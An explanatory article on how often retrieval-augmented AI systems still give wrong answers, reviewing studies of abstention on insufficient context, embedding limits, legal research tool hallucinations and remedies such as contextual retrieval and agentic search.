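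The error labels are not very reliable. Leung and colleagues also labelled 377 errors by hand, choosing the earliest stage that went wrong, and their program's labels matched only 57.8% of the time. The program's labels attributed 32% of these errors to the reader, compared with 25% for the human labels. Few errors were outright inventions, either before the changes to the system (34 of 832) or after (53 of 534). Misreading the retrieved text was far more common.

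### Answering on thin evidence

The formula treats a false answer and an "I don't know" alike if the test counts both as errors, but they are very different for a user, since a refusal after a failed search does little harm. How often a system gives a false answer after a failed search depends partly on whether the reader model detects that the evidence is insufficient.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates prompts that contain enough information from those that do not. Context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A program can apply this definition while a system is running, because it doesn't require knowing the correct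 answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

On those 115 cases, the team sorted each model's answers into correct, declined and hallucinated, which here means simply wrong.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
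| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

When the context was insufficient, the models declined to answer at least half the time, but Gemini and Claude still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. These models date from 2024, and the samples are small, with 63 cases where the context was sufficient and 52 where it was not.

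Joren and colleagues also found that models decline fewer questions when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any text may make a model more confident. The drop alone doesn't show overconfidence, because retrieval made many of the questions answerable. Wrong answers given when the context was insufficient are better evidence of it.

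Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the passages supplied one fact the model lacked, and its training covered the rest.

The team's alternative combines a smaller model's yes-or-no label for sufficiency with the reader's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two into a single score, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. The operator picks the threshold to balance how many questions the system answers against how often those answers are right.

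Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered, the share answered correctly was 2 to 10 percentage points higher with the combined score than with the reader's confidence alone. The gain varied by dataset, and Gemma 27B had none on the hard multi-step questions in MuSiQue.

Training a model to decline did not work as well. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Afterwards, the model declined 1% to 2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

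Commercial products differ sharply in when they decline to answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 web documents into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked each product 1,000 short factual questions three times. For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries", which a system faithful to its documents should decline to answer, and counted any answer as a violation even if it was true.

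| Product | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Declined | Answered a canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The three products have similar accuracy on the questions they attempted, but they differ on the canaries. Google's product answered 53 of 54 canary trials and got 33 of them right, presumably from the model's weights, so it was wrong on 37% of all canary trials. OpenAI's was wrong on 11% and CustomGPT.ai's on 6%. According to do Rosario and colleagues, always answering should do more harm on private documents, where the weights don't contain the right answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

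They also checked whether the wrong answers on the other questions came with sources, which was possible for two of the products. CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Google's system retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers. Those passages may not have contained the answer, so these figures don't show whether the search or the reading failed. Either way, a user can't take the presence of a source as a sign that the answer is right.

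All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest canary rate. They disclose this and took some steps against bias, including using graders from three model families that were not told which product had written each answer. OpenAI leads on their main score, which adds one point for a correct answer and deducts four for a wrong one or for answering a canary. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and the third product could be due to chance.

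CustomGPT.ai's and OpenAI's products differ by one canary question out of 18, which is too small a difference to rank them, so only Google's product stands apart. The OpenAI and Google products received an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's product did not. This makes Google's result look worse, since its product answered nearly every canary question despite the instruction. However, Google's product ran on a fast Flash model with minimal reasoning, because a usage limit ruled out the stronger Pro model.

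### Documents that conflict, go out of date or are wrong

The errors discussed so far are failures to find or use a correct document. A document may also be wrong, and the usual error breakdowns don't count this. Leung and colleagues explicitly exclude faults in the documents, and Butler and Butler use a single, professionally maintained reference work.

Outdated passages can add substantially to the total error. In the earlier example, 86% retrieval accuracy with *m* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.01 gave an error of 7.9%. If 5% of the passages found are out of date and the reader always follows them, the error rises to 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 12.1%. A test whose answer key came from the same documents would still show 7.9%, because the outdated answers would match the key.

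A sufficiency check doesn't solve this. Joren and colleagues count a passage as sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it, even if that answer is false, and they count contradictory passages as insufficient. In the handbook example, the check should flag a problem if the search returns both the 2023 and 2026 refund rules with nothing to show which is current. If the search returns only the 2023 rule, the check will pass it.

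Labels showing the edition would let the reader choose between the two, but chunking often strips out such information, and a paragraph from an old handbook rarely mentions that the handbook has been replaced. A paragraph from the middle of a scientific paper likewise rarely names the author. Banerjee and colleagues tested this related problem with questions that identified papers only by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. When the search covered the whole collection of about 280 papers, the top ten passages included all the evidence for only 48% of the questions.

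When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer depends on which of the two the model follows. Banerjee and colleagues hid two statements in long passages. One said that a certain character was vegan, and the other, falsely, that falafel contains minced lamb. A model that followed the text would conclude that the character can't eat falafel. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% on the same test with true statements to 72% on this one, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed the text, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models did so much less reliably.

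The test counts accepting the false statement as success. This makes sense for a company's own rules, which may be unusual and can only be settled by its documents, but less sense for public facts, where the document may be wrong. *IRB* reports the opposite behaviour as a strength: models that already knew the right answer tended to stick with it when the search returned the wrong material. No single rule for the reader suits both cases, so a developer has to decide how far the documents should outrank the model's own knowledge.

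### What a single vector can retrieve

Part of the search error may come from embedding search itself, which represents each chunk as one vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits how many different result sets a search can return.

Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and every document and query is a vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions. For every set of *k* documents, some query must retrieve exactly that set. Each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher for that query than every document outside it, where γ is a safety margin.

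Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, with queries **q**ₛ and **q**ₜ. Some document **a** is in *S* but not *T*, and some document **b** is in *T* but not *S*. The first query must score **a** at least 2γ above **b**, and the second must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

$$(\mathbf{q}_S-\mathbf{q}_T)\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\;\geq\;4\gamma$$

Since **a** − **b** has a length of at most 2, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. A ball of radius γ around each query therefore overlaps none of the others, and all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, which limits how many small balls fit:

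$$\binom{n}{k}\;\leq\;\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\;\geq\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the vectors need at least 52 dimensions to return any set of 10 documents. They need at least 425 for any set of 100 and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

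The real requirement is higher than these minimums. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test answers, without a language model, which is the best any embedding model could do. For pairs of documents, they extrapolated from small cases that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions at about 250 million.

They also built a dataset called LIMIT with 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. BM25 was nearly perfect, because the questions and documents use the same words. On a smaller version of the test, replacing words with synonyms cut BM25's score by almost 90%, putting it below most of the embedding models.

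The theorem explains less of the LIMIT result than it seems to. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough to solve the small version, which has only 46 documents, when they adjust the vectors directly. But real models with thousands of dimensions failed it. Training one on similar examples hardly helped, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the failure either. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the models.

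The theorem also requires every possible set to be retrievable without mistakes, which is more than most systems need. For the 6,296 news chunks that Banerjee and colleagues searched, with sets of four and the same margin, it requires only 14 dimensions, so their search missed facts for some other reason.

The limit is more likely to matter when users combine conditions freely over a large collection. Weller and colleagues give the example of a request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. It comes from a dataset with 325,000 documents and about 20 right answers per question, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of answers. A staff handbook allows far fewer, because it has only a few thousand chunks and most questions need only one or two of them.

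## How often are retrieval systems still wrong?

The best measurements of retrieval systems in professional use come from law. Lawyers must cite their sources, so a grader can check an answer against them, and several companies make specific promises about hallucination in the research tools they sell. The main test of those promises is still a study by Magesh and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, which covers products as they stood in spring 2024.

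### Three legal research tools and GPT-4

Two of the products, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters, search the large collections of cases and statutes that American lawyers already use. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval.

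The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, 70 had answers that depend on the court or the date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not choose only questions that the products failed.

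People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They called an answer a hallucination if it contained any false statement, however minor, or if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They called an answer incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the question, or was correct but had no citations. A fourth person independently regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

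The paper's counts give these rates. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Three legal tools, Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw, all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI did so by giving better answers. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mainly by leaving most questions without a full answer. When Ask Practical Law AI or Westlaw did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, and GPT-4 gave accurate answers more often than Westlaw did.

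The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led to some confident errors where it would otherwise have declined to answer. The legal tools received only the question.

Retrieval helped most with simple facts. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17 of the 30 factual questions, Westlaw on five and Lexis+ AI on one. But Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 14 of those questions and Westlaw to 23. When asked for the year of a decision, Westlaw gave an incomplete answer nine times out of ten. On questions whose answers depend on the court or date, which are closer to what lawyers pay for, Westlaw hallucinated 41% of the time and GPT-4 49%.

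Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If both products made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so length would explain less than half of the gap.

### What the vendors had promised

Before the study, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval in the Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, a company Thomson Reuters had bought, said that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. LexisNexis had more narrowly promised hallucination-free linked citations.

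An answer can cite a real case and still be wrong. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case, with a real citation, that a different judge had decided. The researchers suspect that the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff, William Luther.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both disputed the findings, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research website LLRX. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish them. It offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the evaluation and said it promised hallucination-free links, not perfection.

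Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test the Westlaw tool and gave the team access only after it had seen the first results released. The team therefore ran the Westlaw questions in late May 2024, a month after the others.

With 202 questions, a measured rate of 17% has a sampling error of about five points either way. The researchers also chose hard questions on purpose, and they say their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, as vendors claimed, so a hard test was appropriate.

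### Real cases, wrong law

Each product showed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and look for a likely cause of any error. An error can have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
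| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from retrieval, while Westlaw's came mostly from how the model read the retrieved passages, even though the two products have similar collections. These labels are informed guesses because the products don't show which passages the model received.

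The second cause is the most specific to law. A source may come from the wrong court, concern a different statute, or state a rule that a later case has abolished. According to one Lexis+ AI answer, when a driver cannot produce identification, police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer named *Arturo D.* as the case that upheld such a search and cited *People v. Lopez*.

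Both cases are real, and *Lopez* does discuss the rule, but it overturned *Arturo D.* The search may well have worked as designed. A court that abolishes a rule has to describe it, so a passage from *Lopez* can match the question closely and still state the old law. If the model receives that passage without the court's conclusion, the old rule looks current. A lawyer who checks only that the link works and that *Lopez* exists won't learn that the answer is the opposite of the law without reading the decision.

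Westlaw had a related fault. Several times it stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the product adds citations after writing the text and drops any case that Westlaw's own database flags as bad law. If so, the safeguard removes the citation but leaves the false statement, so readers have no source to check for the claims that most need checking.

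### Counting claims or counting answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that anyone could assemble from published parts. Each paired one of two search methods, BM25 or the embedding model E5, with one of four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. These machine-generated questions, each reviewed by a legal expert, come from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026).

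The scoring splits each answer into claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. A claim is hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

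| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims hallucinated | GDPR: answers expected, if claims fail independently | GDPR: answers hallucinated | Civil code: answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 39% | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% | 8.3% |
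| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 25% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% | 22.0% |

Between 8% and 48% of answers contained a hallucinated claim. On the GDPR, even the best systems hallucinated in a fifth of their answers. Yet almost all the claims were sound. In the 149 answers from BM25 with GPT-5, 1.5% of claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

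The two rates differ because the answers are long. If an answer makes *M* claims and each has a probability *c* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

$$P(\text{at least one}) \;=\; 1-(1-c)^{M}$$

With *c* = 0.015 and *M* = 17.9, this gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. The measured rate is a little lower, as it is for seven of the eight systems, because hallucinated claims tend to occur in the same answers. BM25 with GPT-5 produced 119 GDPR answers with no hallucinated claims, 15 with one, 11 with two, 3 with three, and 1 with five.

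Someone who pastes a whole answer into a court filing needs the answer-level rate, because one false statement is enough to cause trouble, while the claim-level rate is more useful to someone who checks each statement before using it. BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with GPT-4 have the same answer-level rate, 20.1%, but the answers from BM25 with GPT-5 are more than twice as long, and a given claim in them is half as likely to be unsupported.

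The error rate also depends on what counts as a hallucinated claim. Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count only contradicted claims, not unsupported ones. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the strict rates are lower, at 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers. Depending on the measure, a vendor or critic could truthfully report the same system's error rate as below 1% or as one in five.

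The strict figures should never exceed the ordinary ones, since every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated claim. On the civil code, however, the strict answer-level rate is higher for four of the eight systems. For BM25 with GPT-5 it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%. The paper does not explain this, and the two versions presumably rely on different comparisons. On the GDPR, the strict figures are mostly no higher than the ordinary ones.

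The definition of an error also affects reported error rates outside law. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT on real user traffic, the share of wrong claims was almost equal to the share of answers with a major error, which is possible only because "major" excludes most errors. If each answer contained ten claims and claims failed independently, a 4.5% claim-level error rate would put at least one error in about 37% of answers.

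### The scorer makes mistakes too

Magesh and colleagues stopped at 202 questions because hand grading by lawyers is slow. Das and colleagues ran a larger test using labels from an evaluation program, and they leave expert review of those labels to future work.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well language models do this kind of checking. They produced 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the claims were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something it did not contain. Seven models each received the full decision and one claim at a time.

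The models wrongly accepted between 3.5% and 19% of unsupported claims. They were much better at detecting contradictions than missing support, accepting on average 4% of contradicted claims and 15% of claims with invented additions. The worst model, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted almost half of the additions.

The models also rejected about 2% of supported claims, an error that matters more when the true hallucination rate is low. A checker with that error rate would report a claim-level hallucination rate of about 2% for a system that never hallucinated, which is higher than the 1.5% for BM25 with GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the claims in this test were deliberately tricky and Das and colleagues used different checkers. Still, differences of one or two points in claim-level rates are probably too small to rank systems by.

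### Questions with a false premise

The choice of questions can change the result as much as the choice of measure. Das and colleagues had a separate legal expert write 142 new questions, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code, and ran six of the systems on them. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate on the civil-code benchmark, at 8.3%, but hallucinated in 33.8% of its answers to the expert's civil-code questions. E5 with GPT-4 did best on both sets of new questions, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. Llama ranked near the bottom in both tests, but the top of the ranking changed, although the paper describes the ranking as consistent.

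Many of the expert's questions contained a false premise. One question in the original benchmark is about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. A good answer corrects the premise, but a system may accept it and describe a procedure that doesn't exist. Retrieval gives limited help because the collection has no passage stating that there is no registry, so the search returns the nearest text about assessments.

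Among the expert's GDPR questions, those with false premises had the highest answer-level rate for every system. The table shows the three systems that searched with BM25.

| System | General research | Factual recall | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 53.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 21.9% | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 30.8% |

The effect of false premises is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. There were only 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR, and GPT-4's results on them differed only slightly from its results on general research questions. On the civil code, false premises were the worst category for only two of the six systems. The original benchmark has just 13 such questions, too few to settle the matter.

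Magesh and colleagues found the reverse. False-premise questions had the highest accuracy of their four categories, and GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of 22. The questions may explain the difference. Ten of theirs asked for a case supporting an absurd proposition, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. Magesh and colleagues also gave full marks to an answer that only reported finding no relevant authority. A false premise about a public registry is much more plausible, and the systems had to reject it with little in the question to suggest it was false.

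### Newer products

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested the July 2025 versions of three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. Law firms contributed the questions. Practising lawyers also answered them and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

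The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which searched the web, scored 80%. On the overall score, which also includes source quality and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialist tools' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, where they scored six points higher on average.

The graders gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. A correct but thin answer lost points, and a failure that came with an explanation could earn some. Vals AI notes that the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the products and lost points mostly for brevity. These scores are therefore hard to compare with a 17% or 33% hallucination rate. The questions also told each product which jurisdiction to search, which removes one common source of error. On the 14 questions that involved several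 jurisdictions, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

The choice of products is a larger problem. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one vendor that stayed in. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) reported that all the market leaders were missing. The average probably overstates how well the field performs, because it covers only companies that agreed to publish.

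A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) measured the work people hand in after using a tool, which is closer to practice. In the trial, 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, or with no AI. According to the summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, both tools greatly raised productivity. Students with o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations, while students with Vincent AI had roughly the same rate of hallucinations as those without AI.

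This is the most favourable result for retrieval in law, and it uses the right comparison, since people also misread cases. But the students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial does not measure how many mistakes the tool made. The result also may not apply to a tired lawyer with a deadline, who may check less.

That kind of failure occurred in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal before the federal Sixth Circuit. A court-appointed lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs. The judges became suspicious because one brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real.

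The briefs also misdescribed two precedents. They said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, when it had upheld one. They cited *Anthony* as a case that lacked evidence that the defendant directed anyone, but that defendant had conceded the point and won on a different one. The lawyer had spent six hours on the first draft and admitted he had not checked it properly. The Sixth Circuit denied him payment, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real cases did not excuse him, and pointed to the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning about tools from trusted providers.

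*Farris* gives no error rate because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have drafted with the same product. But it shows that a Thomson Reuters tool in use after August 2025 could still produce the kinds of error found in 2024, such as false descriptions of real cases.

None of these newer studies measures the current research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the market. The Vals AI report of October 2025 did not include them. A Vals AI report that February tested CoCounsel, but on other tasks, such as summarising documents, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Das and colleagues tested no commercial legal product. The 17% and 33% figures describe software that both companies have since replaced or revised, a caution also given in the 2026 LLRX article.

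The test could be repeated. Magesh and colleagues published a random half of their questions and grades and kept back the rest, so that a later test could use questions that no model had seen in training. A repeat would need the vendors' cooperation, or at least their tolerance, because LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries and the researchers had to paste in each question by hand.

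## What lowers the remaining error?

The remedies act on different terms of the earlier formula, error = (1 − *r*)*m* + *ru*. Better search raises the retrieval accuracy *r*. A reader that declines to answer when it lacks evidence gives fewer false answers after a failed search. A check on the finished answer can catch mistakes whether or not the search succeeded. Each remedy uses more tokens (words or parts of words, the unit in which vendors bill), adds waiting time, loses text or requires training work.

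### Adding context to chunks, and reranking

Chunking can separate a sentence from the words that explain it, as with the typhoon passage that called the Philippines "the country". Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post from 2024, describes a fix applied before any search. A language model reads the whole document and one chunk from it, then writes a short note, usually 50 to 100 tokens, that places the chunk in the document. A program puts the note in front of the chunk and indexes the two together for embedding search and BM25. A chunk about a company's revenue growing by 3% then also includes the company's name and the quarter, so a search for either can find it.

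Anthropic tested this on code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured the percentage of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks.

| Search method | Relevant documents missed | Reduction from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5.7% | – |
| Embeddings with notes | 3.7% | 35% |
| Embeddings and BM25, both with notes | 2.9% | 49% |
| The same, with a reranker choosing 20 chunks from 150 | 1.9% | 67% |

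The 67% is a relative reduction in missed documents, not in wrong answers. The absolute reduction was 3.8 percentage points. If half of the avoided misses would have led to a wrong answer, the error rate would fall by about two points. Weaker search systems have more room to improve. In Butler and Butler's legal test, for example, embedding models missed the right passage for up to 48% of questions, though the same relative reduction may not hold there.

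The notes gave the largest improvement, 2.0 points, compared with 0.8 for keyword search and 1.0 for the reranker. Anthropic also tried attaching a general summary of the document to every chunk and saw very little gain, so the note has to describe the particular chunk.

Anthropic put the one-time cost of writing the notes at $1.02 per million document tokens, using a small 2024 model and 800-token chunks. That price depends on caching, which lets the model reuse its processing of a document across chunks. An edited document needs new notes. The reranker adds a cost to every question and slightly delays the answer. Anthropic ran the test itself and sells the model that wrote the notes.

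### Putting more text in the prompt

The same post advises skipping the search for collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, and putting everything in the prompt. Several commercial models now accept a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages by the same ratio, which is far longer than most staff handbooks.

Putting the whole collection in the prompt eliminates search misses, but the model still has to find and use the right sentence. It also has to process the whole collection for each question. Twenty chunks of 800 tokens come to 16,000 tokens, and a 200,000-token prompt is more than twelve times as long. According to Anthropic, caching can cut the cost of repeated text by up to 90%.

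*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) measured how accuracy changes as the prompt grows. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The benchmark, RIKER, starts from a database of invented people, companies and contracts, which a program uses to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and no language model has to grade. The models received an entire collection of these documents in the prompt, without any search. Roig tested 33 open-weight models on a collection of about 32,000 tokens, 24 of them at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000.

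About a tenth of the questions are about something that is not in the documents, such as a person who is never mentioned or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which the model gave a specific answer.

In Roig's main results, the fabrication rate rose between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens for only four of the 11 models and fell for the other seven, although Roig concludes that most models fabricate more as the prompt gets longer. The smallest collection had only 11 such questions, each asked eight times, so a single question could move a model's rate by nine points. A follow-up with 600 such questions gives a better baseline. Roig writes that the follow-up used the 128,000-token collection, but the reported totals come to about 27,500 tokens per question, which matches the smallest collection.

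| Model | Fabrication, 32K, 11 questions | Fabrication, 32K, 600 questions | Fabrication, 200K | Multi-document accuracy, 32K | Multi-document accuracy, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 15.2% | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 95.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% | 86.6% | 55.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 86.6% | 19.6% |

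Three of these four models fabricate more at 200,000 tokens than at the better baseline. Roig is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size ranges from a few points to a collapse in GLM-4.6.

Accuracy falls much more clearly on questions that need several documents, such as how many leases one landlord holds. Qwen3-Next-80B lost 33 points on these, but only 2.6 points (from 91.4% to 88.8%) on questions that a single document answers. At 200,000 tokens, it also failed to finish 13% of the multi-document questions because it kept writing until it hit its output limit. Long prompts therefore seem a better substitute for search when users look up single facts than when they count or compare.

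Roig tested no closed commercial models, and the strongest current ones may do better. Roig also did not test the same questions with shorter prompts containing retrieved passages, so it is unclear whether those would have improved the results.

### Searching more than once

An ordinary pipeline searches once, with the user's own words. In an agentic system, the language model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again before answering. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft on top of an existing company search engine. With its four tools, the model can search the collection, look for a phrase inside one document, open a document at a chosen line, and summarise its notes when the prompt is filling up. It may take up to 15 rounds but made fewer than five tool calls on average.

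On BRIGHT, a set of 861 questions from online forums, the team measured the share of relevant documents that the system ranked first. A single search scored 8.4% and the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6%, so the team claims a 5.9-fold improvement. But the single search used Microsoft's own engine, which the team acknowledges gives up some quality for speed and scale. The best embedding model scored 27.8% with one search, and the agent's improvement over that is 1.8-fold. The agent used 52,300 tokens per question, and the single search used 20,400.

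Their test on FinanceBench is a better guide to how much accuracy is left to gain. It has 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages. GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly as an agent and 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages. Repeated search had removed nearly all the error that came from searching, so the remaining error was mostly the 6% that came from reading and calculating. The agent used 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

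The agent did badly when the evidence was spread across several documents. In the part of BRIGHT on the programming language Pony, which has about seven relevant documents per question, the agent scored 7.1% with Claude and 4.8% with GPT-5-mini, while plain BM25 scored 5.4%. Suresh and colleagues think the agent reads a few promising documents deeply when it should gather many. In trials before release, they sent only complex questions to the agent and simple ones to ordinary retrieval, which avoids the agent's extra cost on questions that don't need it.

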